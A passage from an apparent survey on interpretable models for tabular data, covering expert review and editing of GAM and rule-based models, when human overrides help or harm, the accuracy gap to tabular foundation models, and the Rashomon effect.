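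The doctors were right 91% of the time when they read a value off a graph. They also judged 30 yes-or-no statements each, such as whether a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30, and got 83% right. Guessing would give 50%, so people who knew about two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score about the same. Medical specialists scored 89% and doctors still in training 78%. The typical doctor still felt "certain" that they had understood the graphs, and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they read them.

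The doctors did about as well on the graphs that contradicted medical knowledge as on the others, which suggests that they read the curves instead of answering from memory. They complained most about faint heat maps and about curves that jumped up and down with small changes in a measurement.

Finding a fault in practice is harder than it was in this test, because each statement directed the doctors to the relevant part of the curve. Someone inspecting a new model has to notice the odd part unprompted, and has to look through 68 graphs instead of eight. However, the researchers left out the error bars and histograms that would help a real reader recognise a curve based on very few patients.

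### Agreeing on what is wrong

Hegselmann and colleagues also asked the doctors whether they would keep each graph in the model. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if everyone agrees and about 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. Alpha was 0.01. It would have been 1 if all twelve doctors had kept the four sensible graphs and rejected the four that contradicted medical knowledge.

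The researchers had expected little agreement, because the doctors could interpret the question in many ways. Some doctors kept most of the graphs and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only what matched their own knowledge. Still, a hospital would have got quite different models depending on which of these doctors it asked to clean up the original.

People who have more ways to edit a model don't necessarily agree more. Wang and colleagues tested the editing program GAM Changer with seven data scientists who already used GAMs at work. They gave them a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay a loan. The model's score for repaying rose as a borrower's debts went from 0% to 3% of income, stayed level up to 8% and then fell. The researchers suggested raising the scores at the low end.

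Five of the seven thought the low scores there made sense, since people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of them raised the scores anyway. One wanted the curve to run in a single direction and expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to reflect inexperience. The other didn't want to punish people for having no debt. A third person was uncomfortable with the edit and would have consulted finance experts first. A fourth kept the rise but smoothed out some small bumps, which they thought were probably overfitting.

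These people mostly agreed about borrowers but disagreed about what a lender should do. More data wouldn't settle whether it is fair to give someone a worse score for having no debt. The argument about open accounts does depend on facts, and it is doubtful. The program fits all the curves together, so if the model already includes the number of accounts, the debt curve probably shows a pattern that this number doesn't capture. Flattening the curve would then discard that information.

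Experts can agree more closely on a narrower question. In *Towards Model-informed Precision Dosing with Expert-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Kang, Chiu and colleagues (2021) had kidney specialists review rules for dosing an anaemia drug, learned from data on 283 patients at a hospital in Taiwan. The specialists confirmed most of the rules, questioned a few and agreed closely about doses. They shared the target of keeping a patient's haemoglobin within a set range. Retraining with their feedback brought the rules closer to the specialists' own practice, but that doesn't necessarily make them better for patients.

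People might inspect models better if each person saw graphs suited to them. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* with 108 people who had at least two years of management experience. They trained 92 versions of an explainable boosting machine that predicted bicycle rentals with similar accuracy. The versions differed in how many features and heat maps they had, how finely they divided each feature, and whether some curves could only rise or only fall. Half of the participants rated a series of versions while a program learned what they found helpful and chose one for them. The others got a random version. Everyone then wrote five business insights based on their graphs.

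The insights scored 1.82 out of 6 on average with the chosen versions and 1.88 with the random ones, a difference well within chance. Participants also found the two kinds equally useful and easy to use. Rosenberger and colleagues stress that the program settled on 44 different versions for 53 people, which they take as a sign of diverse needs, but assigning the 92 available versions at random would produce about 40 different ones. Better evidence for diverse needs is that individuals rated certain kinds of graph consistently high or low. The participants weren't looking for faults, so the experiment doesn't show whether personal graphs would help with that.

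### Fifteen clinicians rate 126 rules

A review is more useful if experts commit to a judgment before they see the results. A doctor who looks at a finished curve can nearly always think of a reason for its shape. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, avoided this by hiding the results from the experts.

They used the same records of 24,508 intensive care patients in which Chang and colleagues had found the drop in risk at a filled-in oxygen value. A method called RuleFit produced the rules in three steps:

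1. It trained a large set of small decision trees to predict death in hospital.
2. It turned each path through a tree into a rule that a patient either meets or doesn't, for example being over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score. This gave about 2,000 rules.
3. It fitted a logistic regression to the rules, with a penalty on the size of the weights that pushed most of them to zero. That left 126 rules.

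Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then saw a description of the patients covered by each rule. Without knowing how many had died, they rated each group's risk of death relative to that of all patients, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". The task took 41 minutes on average.

The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' ratings and once by actual death rates, and used the difference between the two ranks as a measure of disagreement. Overall, the groups that clinicians considered riskier did die more often. The largest disagreements had several causes:

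| What clinicians expected | What the records showed | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with very low coma scores are in great danger | Less danger than expected | The database gave the lowest score to patients on breathing tubes, whom staff couldn't assess |
| Patients with good oxygen values are fairly safe | More danger than expected | Many patients with a measured value were on breathing tubes |
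| Patients over 80 are in danger | Less danger than expected if they were otherwise stable | Clinicians overestimated the effect of age |
| High urea or bilirubin raises the risk somewhat | More danger than expected | Clinicians underestimated these tests |

The first two rows exposed faults in the data. Among patients with coma scores below 8, 28% of those without a breathing tube died, compared with 19% of those with one. The original data didn't include who was on a tube, so the researchers reconstructed this from a later release of the database. The missing information also explained the oxygen rule, because the model was using the oxygen measure partly as a proxy for being on a tube. Among patients with high oxygen values, 4.6% of those without a tube died, much as the clinicians had expected, compared with 13% of those with one.

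For the last two rows, the researchers concluded that the clinicians were wrong. Deleting every rule that clinicians disputed would have removed the coding error, but also true information about age and urea. Disagreement with a rule is therefore a good reason to investigate it before deciding whether to delete it.

Gennatas and colleagues then tested deleting disputed rules without investigating them. They removed the most disputed rules first, refitted the model and measured its AUC on three sets of patients. Removing rules lowered the AUC on unseen patients from the same records, but raised it on the same patients after the database's managers had rebuilt the records and changed some values, and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. When the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, performance fell again, presumably because the model had become too simple.

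The ratings also reduced the amount of training data needed. When tested on the rebuilt records, models limited to the less disputed rules stopped improving after about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules did so after about 800. This advantage disappeared when the researchers both trained and tested the models on the rebuilt records.

This is the best evidence so far that experts' judgements about rules can improve predictions, though the benefit appeared only on data that differed from the training data. However, it doesn't cover the asthma problem. The later patients came from the same hospital, so the test mainly covered changes over time and in record-keeping, not differences in how hospitals treat patients.

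Deleting a rule is all or nothing. A softer version keeps every rule but shrinks the disputed ones, by choosing the weights that minimise

prediction error + *λ* × Σ (|Δₖ| / *σ*ₖ) × |*c*ₖ|

Here *c*ₖ is the weight of rule *k*, Δₖ is the disagreement between the clinicians and the data, and *σ*ₖ is the spread of the clinicians' ratings. A rule gets a heavy penalty when the clinicians agree with each other but not with the data. If they disagree with each other, *σ*ₖ is larger and the penalty is lighter. The number *λ* sets how much to trust the clinicians over the data, and at zero their ratings have no effect.

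Researchers usually choose *λ* by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on records held back from training. Gennatas and colleagues point out that, with enough data, this method will always give zero, because the held-back records contain the same faults as the training records. Choosing *λ* properly requires data from a different time or, better, a different hospital.

### When people write the rules themselves

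The clinicians only rated rules, but participants in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) could rewrite them. The 43 participants were non-experts aged 19 to 30, recruited from a university mailing list, who worked on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. The model was a neural network, shown as a small decision tree that imitated it. Unlike an ordinary post hoc explanation, this tree could be used to change the model. When a participant edited it, the program converted the new tree back into a network, so the predictions changed too.

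The researchers trained the network on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline rule based on another part, so the participants knew something that the network didn't. One group could only read the tree. A second group edited it by hand, and a third could also ask the program to adjust their thresholds or rearrange their rules. The models' average accuracy was:

| Group | On the network's original data | On the data behind the guideline |
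|---|---|---|
| Read only | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edited by hand | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with the program's help | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Participants who edited the network by hand gained 22 points on one kind of data but lost 19 on the original data. They had replaced much of what the network had learned instead of repairing the part that didn't fit. With the program's help, participants lost about half as much on the original data and spent 3.4 minutes editing instead of 7.2. The overall difference between the groups in the last column wasn't statistically significant.

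People who edited a model understood it better. In the heart disease task, those who had edited the tree by hand could predict the model's answer 89% of the time without looking at the tree, compared with 61% for those who had only read it. This is partly because the editors had written the rules themselves.

Most of the 14 people who edited by hand preferred rules that followed their own logic over the more accurate guideline. They often asked for help with thresholds, such as what counts as a normal blood pressure. A doctor would know what blood pressure is normal, but might be just as unsure how much to raise the score for asthma.

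*Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation* (Nikitin and Kaski, 2021) found much larger gains when people could see a model's mistakes. In one of its two studies, ten participants wrote 281 rules to help a model trained on film reviews recognise positive and negative reviews of other products. The program combined these rules with the old model's predictions, and accuracy improved on most topics. In the other study, which used artificial data designed to mislead the old model, ten people's rules raised accuracy from 0% to 99.8%. But the participants knew the right answer for each case the model had got wrong, whereas nobody could have given the Pittsburgh doctors a list of asthma patients who had died at home because of the model.

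### Overriding one prediction at a time

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people notice when a single prediction is wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model had either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its prediction. The predictions were the same, so any difference in people's estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

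The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. To create a large error, the researchers showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high:

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did seeing the weights make people correct the error less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Yes |
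| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people who were busy with the weights overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants also guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, so they may have based their own estimates on a figure that was too high. The last two experiments fit this explanation, since an early estimate or a warning made people look at the apartment itself.

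People who had the model's help priced ordinary apartments more accurately than people without it, but their adjustments made the model's predictions less accurate on average. They followed a simple model with visible weights no more closely than a black box with eight features. The model overpriced a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw its prediction improved on it, but people who had never seen the model were more accurate still.

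Participants from the public did poorly at overriding individual predictions, but these results don't count against inspecting and editing a model's rules. The researchers designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights, which made it obvious that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. Participants saw the same weights but couldn't change them. Someone with an editing tool could have limited the value of extra bathrooms once and corrected the price of every such apartment.

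### Clinical judgement and formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies of predictions such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical methods consistently did better than skilled people. Many clinicians were sceptical, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, but later reviews supported Meehl. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl found across 136 studies that the formula almost always did at least as well as the person.

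Formulas have a reliable but not huge advantage over human judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour, and substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites another review, covering psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, in which the average advantage was only 0.12 standard deviations. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* notes newer research in which simple rules of thumb, proposed as models of how people think, sometimes beat statistical models.

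Most of this research compares a person with a formula, but a doctor who overrides a model has already seen its prediction and could in principle follow it whenever it is right. The apartment experiments suggest that people don't do this reliably, at least when they know nothing that the model doesn't. A doctor may well know more, such as that a patient with mild pneumonia keeps vomiting up the antibiotics. If the model has no feature for vomiting, the doctor has a good reason to override its recommendation to send the patient home.

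Several researchers have proposed that people should choose what to take into account and a formula should combine it. Editing a model's rules fits this proposal well. A doctor who removes the asthma rule decides whether and how asthma should count, and the model still adds up the findings. Overriding a prediction requires the doctor to weigh all the findings at once, which people do worse than formulas.

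*A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* points out that many practitioners don't believe their own decisions are suboptimal, and they may not use a model if they are forbidden to override it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its predictions, even slightly. A hospital that allows small adjustments could therefore lose a little accuracy but still make better decisions than if its doctors ignored the model.

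### When correction helps and when it harms

Some arithmetic shows how selective overrides have to be. Suppose a model gives a yes-or-no recommendation and is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A doctor reverses a share *h* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones. The overrides reduce the number of errors only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If a model is wrong for 10 patients in 100 and the doctor catches half of those errors, 5 patients benefit. But if the doctor also reverses a tenth of the 90 correct recommendations, 9 patients are worse off, and total errors rise from 10 to 14. To reduce errors overall, the doctor would have to reverse fewer than 1 in 18 correct recommendations. If the model were wrong for only 2 patients in 100 and the doctor still caught half of the errors, the limit would be 1 in 98. An override is therefore more likely to do harm when the model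 is more accurate.

The calculation changes if one kind of error is much worse. Suppose all 100 recommendations were to send a patient home, and wrongly sending someone home is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. Catching 5 dangerous discharges then prevents as much harm as 100 unnecessary admissions would cause, and the doctor in the example caused only 9. A hospital could reasonably let doctors admit anyone the model recommends sending home, but ask for a second opinion before they send home someone the model recommends admitting. It could also ask doctors for their own estimate first and have the software flag unusual patients, since both seemed to help in the apartment experiments.

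Experts who edit rules risk treating every surprise as a fault. Their edits are best justified when they can check the cause of a surprise outside the model, as with the coma scores, where the database's managers confirmed how staff had recorded patients on breathing tubes. They are more likely to do harm when they replace a whole set of learned rules with their own, or when the surprise comes from a gap in their own knowledge, as with age and urea. Asking several experts to rate rules separately, before they see the data, helps to distinguish a shared objection from one doctor's opinion. This takes little time, as the fifteen clinicians needed about ten hours in total to rate all 126 rules.

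## The accuracy cost on tabular data

A readable model may predict less accurately than the best black box. Researchers have measured this loss many times on tabular data, such as hospital or loan records. Older comparisons usually found it small, but it has since grown because the best black boxes have improved faster than readable models.

### Hospitals, lenders and courts

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on their two hospital tasks. These are the AUCs on test patients:

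| Model | Readable? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC on pneumonia and almost matched boosted trees on readmission, though its readmission model had more terms than anyone could read. Its lead on pneumonia is uncertain because about 470 of the test patients died, which gives each AUC a standard error of roughly 0.01. The clearest difference in the table is between two readable models on readmission, where replacing logistic regression's straight lines with curves and heat maps raised the AUC by 0.03.

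The table leaves out the neural network from the 1990s. It scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same pneumonia patients, so it would have scored about the same as the GA2M. If the Pittsburgh team had had a GA2M, they might have lost no accuracy by rejecting the network.

Lending offers a similar case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain black-box models, using anonymised records of about 10,000 applicants for loans against their homes. Rather than explain a black box, a team from Duke University entered a readable model. It adds up scores within groups of related features, such as those about missed payments, and then combines the group results. Its AUC was 0.806, compared with 0.792 for a neural network and 0.789 for boosted trees. The differences were within the margin of error.

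The best-known comparison in criminal justice involves COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use. Elaine Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS, their rule-list method, on records from Broward County, Florida. The rule list it produced predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list was right about two-thirds of the time, about as often as COMPAS.

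People still dispute what this comparison proves. Critics of COMPAS often say that it uses 137 pieces of information, but the company that sells it replied that the risk score uses only six. The rule list also had an advantage, because it learned from Broward County's own records and COMPAS did not. The economist Matias Barenstein found that the journalists who compiled those records had applied the two-year limit inconsistently, which made re-arrest look more common than it was. COMPAS is also a poor stand-in for a complex model, because it is secret but may not be complex. Complex models trained on the same records provide a better test, and they did about as well as the rule list.

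Earlier work had found similar results. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand compared simple and complex models across a standard collection of datasets and found that the simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of the complex ones. The remaining gap can still be noticeable. Suppose guessing the most common answer is wrong for 40% of people and the best model is wrong for 10%. A simple model that achieves 90% of this improvement is wrong for 13%, which is 30 more mistakes per 1,000 people.

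In 2021, Rudin and colleagues made the stronger claim that most machine-learning methods have similar accuracy on tabular data, and that interpretable models are generally no less accurate than black boxes.

### Benchmarks with many datasets

A few well-known datasets can't show how often that claim holds. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tested seven kinds of GAM and seven other common models on 20 datasets. Five of the other models were black boxes: random forests, two kinds of boosted trees and two neural networks. The researchers tuned every model, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability.

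A more readable model therefore isn't always less accurate, but the best readable model may not always match the best black box. The black boxes tested also didn't include the newest kind, which now leads the rankings.

Billa and colleagues used far more datasets, 137 for regression (predicting a quantity) and 79 for classification (choosing between two classes). They compared nine models on regression and seven on classification. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) did best in regression, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. In classification, the EBM had a slight lead and most of the others were too close to rank clearly.

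But every method in the comparison was interpretable. The results can help someone choose among interpretable models, but they don't measure how much accuracy that person would lose by not using a black box. The "interpretability tax" that Billa and colleagues describe is extra training time, not lost accuracy.

Their results do show that, among interpretable models, those that are easier to read can be less accurate. In regression, plain linear models were easy to read and among the least accurate. Adding squares and products of features made them more accurate but gave them many more terms. Forecasts of bicycle traffic have shown a similar trade-off.

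In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) compared a GA2M, a readable type of model, with black boxes. They built it from smooth curves and entered it in TALENT, a benchmark of 300 datasets with published results for about 30 other models. It ranked 7th of 32 in classification and 11th of 29 in regression. They describe both rankings as in the top third, although 11th of 29 is just outside it. They used the same settings for every dataset, so tuning might have improved the results.

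### Is a model with every pair still readable?

The GA2M of Dimitriadis and colleagues has a heat map for every pair of features. With *n* features, that makes

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

heat maps. Eight features give 28, which an expert could check in an afternoon. For the pneumonia data, reading all 1,035 heat maps and the 46 curves would take 18 hours at one minute each, compared with less than an hour for the 2015 model.

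Many of the heat maps would also be hard to judge. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of theirs contained detailed patterns in regions with no data. An expert can't tell from the heat map alone whether such a pattern is a sensible guess or an accident. Their ranking therefore shows that a sum of curves and pair terms can be accurate, but not how accurate a model would be if it were small enough for a doctor to inspect.

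In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. They trained models for two public policy problems, then asked people to anticipate each model's output and identify its most important feature. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and how well people understood a model, but people understood black boxes with explanations about as well as interpretable models. They suggest that extra information about a model can confuse people. This is evidence that a readable form doesn't guarantee understanding, but Bell and colleagues didn't test whether people could find and correct a bad rule, which requires access to the rule itself.

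### Foundation models raise the standard

For about a decade, boosted trees were usually the most accurate models for tabular data, but tabular foundation models have now overtaken them. These are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A hospital, for example, can use one without training it further. It gives the network records of past patients, with their outcomes, and of new patients, and the network predicts the new patients' outcomes.

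The best-known family is TabPFN. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, its developers trained the second version on about 100 million artificial datasets. In 2025 they reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it could in 2.8 seconds beat combinations of other models tuned for four hours. Such a model has no curve for asthma that a doctor could redraw.

TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that its maintainers keep up to date, includes both foundation models and the EBM. It ranks them by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. The ratings give the expected share of datasets on which model A beats model B:

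1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Here *A* and *B* are the two ratings. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000. Elo counts only wins and losses, so TabArena also reports improvability. This is the average percentage by which a model would have to reduce its error to match the best model on each dataset, according to *Distance from the Best* in the guide to evaluma, a program for comparing models.

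*TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new foundation model, reproduces the full ranking of 99 entries from October 2026. The last column below applies the Elo formula:

| Model | Kind | Elo | Improvability | Expected to beat the EBM on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% | 98% of datasets |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% | 98% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% | 97% |
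| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1,561 | 12.5% | 85% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% | 71% |
| EBM | GA2M | 1,254 | 20.6% | – |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear | 988 | 33.8% | 18% |

The last three are the tuned versions, each combining the predictions of several models with different settings. The EBM is clearly better than a linear model, usually worse than boosted trees and almost always worse than the leading foundation models.

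The EBM does worse in regression than in classification. By the same formula, LightGBM would beat it on about nine in ten regression datasets but only two in three classification datasets. This fits the results of Billa and colleagues, since the EBM can be the most accurate readable model for regression and still be much less accurate than the black boxes.

The gap between the EBM and the best model has widened. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the EBM's improvability was 14.4% and LightGBM's was 8.3%. The comparison over time is rough because the list of models has changed, and the EBM looks worse mainly because the list now includes stronger models. It hasn't clearly lost ground to LightGBM, which has also fallen behind the leaders. The best results are still improving. In November, *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reported results that put an updated version of LimiX-2 at 1,998.

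Other benchmarks also favour foundation models over boosted trees. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, by mindfulmodeler, reports an overall win rate of about 83% for the newer models on 189 classification tasks. So Rudin and colleagues' claim that most methods perform similarly on tabular data was more plausible in 2021 than it is now.

### What the gap means in patients

An Elo rating doesn't show how many people a less accurate model would affect. A rough calculation can. On TabArena's classification datasets, improvability was 22.1% for the EBM, 19.3% for LightGBM and 4.1% for LimiX-2. For tasks with two classes, the benchmark measures error as 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.850, its error would be 0.150, and an average gap would put LimiX-2's error at about

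0.150 × (1 − 0.221) / (1 − 0.041) = 0.122

That is an AUC of 0.878. The same calculation gives LightGBM 0.855.

Now suppose that a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,100 will die, and can give extra attention to the 2,000 with the highest predicted risk. Suppose also that the scores of the patients who die and those who survive follow two bell curves of equal width. The results are:

| Model | AUC | Patients flagged who will die | Patients missed who will die |
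|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.850 | 722 | 378 |
| LightGBM | 0.855 | 732 | 368 |
| LimiX-2 | 0.878 | 781 | 319 |

The EBM misses 10 more of the patients who will die than LightGBM does, and 59 more than LimiX-2 does. Those 59 misses would lead to fewer than 59 extra deaths, because extra attention won't save everyone and some of the missed patients will get good care anyway.

The calculation applies an average gap to one hospital, where the real gap could be much larger or smaller. The difference of 0.023 between LightGBM and LimiX-2 is at least realistic. The consultancy AIMultiple found similar gaps when it compared AUCs directly on tables that mix numbers and categories. On tables with 1,001 to 10,000 rows, LimiX-2 averaged 0.855 and the best older method averaged 0.834. On larger tables, the leading foundation models averaged 0.892 and LightGBM averaged 0.876.

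### Where curves and pairs fall short

A GA2M can lose a lot of accuracy when the outcome depends on the combination of three or more features. For example, suppose an alarm has three switches, each equally likely to be on or off regardless of the others, and sounds when an odd number of them are on. Even when the positions of two switches are known, there is a 50% chance that the alarm is sounding, because that depends on the third. The GA2M's curves and heat maps are therefore all flat, and its predictions are right only half the time, while a decision tree with eight leaves would be right every time.

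Real data are rarely this extreme, but one dataset that Dimitriadis and colleagues used comes fairly close. The task is to predict how far the end of a simulated robot arm is from a target, given the angles of its eight joints. The direction of each segment depends on all the joints before it, so no pair of angles is very informative on its own. Their GA2M included all 28 pairs but explained only 61% of the variation in distance, compared with 82% for LightGBM.

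*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes the same distinction: GAMs lose accuracy on data dominated by such complex interactions but remain competitive on many tables, particularly small ones. Such interactions do not seem to dominate the pneumonia data. Adding ten pairs of features to the GAM raised its AUC by only 0.003, and the black boxes, which could use any combination of features, did no better.

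Researchers are trying to reduce the loss by choosing better pairs of features or by allowing larger combinations. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) takes the first approach, using a black-box model to find pairs for a readable model. *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions* (2026) takes the second. An expert can read a heat map of two features, but a graph of three or four is much harder to draw and check.

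### When new cases differ from the old ones

Most of these comparisons divide each dataset at random, so the test cases resemble the training cases. But a hospital's future patients may differ from those in the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested whether their GA2M would handle such a change, called distribution shift, better than LightGBM.

For each of 40 regression datasets, a search program cut out regions that would be hard to predict from the remaining data. With house prices, for example, it might remove all the mid-sized houses in one area. Both models trained on what was left and then predicted the missing cases. The researchers measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. Four of the datasets show how much the results varied:

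| Dataset | GA2M, ordinary test | LightGBM, ordinary test | GA2M, missing region | LightGBM, missing region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
| Miami house prices | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.20 | −0.26 |
| Robot arm | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Computer activity | 0.99 | 0.98 | −111 | −5.7 |

Dimitriadis and colleagues based their conclusion on 22 of the 40 datasets. On those, the GA2M's R² fell by an average of 0.25 less than LightGBM's, and it fell less on 18 of the 22. Two datasets account for more than half of the difference, and without them the average difference is 0.10.

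They left out the other 18 datasets, mostly because neither model could predict the missing region at all. These included the computer activity data and a smaller version of the same data on which the GA2M's R² was −232 and LightGBM's −5.5. Putting just those two back would turn the GA2M's average advantage into a huge disadvantage. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing how much accuracy each model loses while both are still useful. But a hospital also needs to know how badly a model can fail, and the GA2M failed far worse here.

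A likely reason is that smooth curves can swing to extreme values where there are no data to constrain them. Boosted trees mostly predict values near the outcomes in their training data. An EBM also consists of trees, so it may avoid these failures, but it may also lack the smooth model's advantage.

Billa and colleagues tested a different kind of shift. In regression, they trained each model without a quarter of the range of outcomes and tested it on that quarter, like training a model on cheap and mid-priced houses and then using it to value expensive ones. The EBM and symbolic regression stayed near the top of the ranking, while decision trees and linear models with squared and product terms fell. The comparison included no black boxes, so it shows only which readable models held up best.

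Foundation models rely on the past cases they are given, and *TabAbax* warns that mislabelled or unrepresentative cases can make their predictions worse without any visible sign. Nobody seems to have directly compared foundation models with EBMs under the kind of shift that Dimitriadis and colleagues studied.

### How the method of comparison changes the answer

Tuning alone can create or remove a gap. With default settings, the EBM's Elo rating on TabArena was 1,192 and LightGBM's was 1,184, which would suggest that readability doesn't reduce accuracy. Tuning and combining several versions put LightGBM 156 points ahead. The choice of comparison model also matters. CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, reached 1,361 with its default settings, beating even the tuned EBM.

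Readable models can also get too little tuning. The original IGANN paper reported that IGANN, a GAM built from small neural networks, could outperform the EBM. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and they attribute the difference to the EBM's lack of pair terms in the earlier test.

Combining models also makes the comparison less fair. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers should support claims of record performance, notes that TabArena's developers consider combining models essential for showing each method at its best. But the EBM's rating of 1,254 belongs to a combination of several EBMs. For a doctor who wants one set of curves to inspect and edit, the relevant rating is the single tuned EBM's 1,220.

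Averages can hide or exaggerate the loss in accuracy. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that Elo gives each dataset equal influence but, unlike improvability, ignores the size of the differences. A black box that always won by 0.001 would get the same rating as one that always won by 0.1. Improvability, in turn, makes small differences look large when the error is already low. Raising an AUC from 0.990 to 0.995 halves the error and counts as 50%, while raising it from 0.70 to 0.71 counts as about 3%. Improvability also overstates what a hospital would gain by switching to any one black box, because no single model matches the best result on every dataset.

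For the same reason, the measured accuracy gap depends on the choice of datasets. GA2Ms would look far less accurate than black boxes on a benchmark full of problems like the robot arm, but about as accurate on one full of problems like pneumonia. Instead of relying on a benchmark, a hospital can train an EBM and a strong black box on its own records and test both on the same later patients. Using a foundation model as the black box makes this quick, since it needs no further training.

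Even that test can overstate how much accuracy a readable model loses, because part of the black box's lead may come from patterns like the asthma rule, which a doctor would want to remove.

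## Why many different models score about the same

On the pneumonia data, a GA2M, a random forest and boosted trees had AUCs within about 0.01 of each other, although they work in very different ways. The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, called this pattern the Rashomon effect in a 2001 essay. The name comes from a 1950 Japanese film in which several people give believable but conflicting accounts of the same crime.

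Breiman's second claim in the essay was that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. For example, he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that his first claim undermines his second, because if a great many different models fit the data about equally well, some of them are probably simple.

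Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between interpretability and accuracy because the simple models he had in mind were linear models and CART trees, not GAMs or optimal trees. Computers in 1984, when CART appeared, couldn't have searched for the best tree.

One commenter on the essay, Bruce Hoadley, had worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac (now FICO). He reported that models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data, and that his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin says it is the norm when outcomes are hard to predict. When she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the power engineers could read and use to point out problems in the data.

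### Counting the good models

To test Rudin's reply, one needs an exact definition of "about equally well". The Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen kind whose error on the training data is within a fixed margin of the best:

*R* = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*_best) + *θ* }

Here *F* is the collection of all models considered, such as all decision trees with up to five levels of questions. *L* is the average error, *f*_best is the model with the lowest error and *θ* is the margin. If the best tree is wrong for 28% of people and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong for at most 29%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in *F* that belong to the set.

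Semenova, Rudin and Parr proved in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (2019) that a large enough set of models that score about the same must contain simple ones, provided that every complex model has a simple one close to it. For example, suppose a model predicts high risk for everyone above a certain age. Complex models can use any cut-off, such as 61.7 years, while simple ones can use only multiples of ten. Every complex model is then within five years of a simple one.

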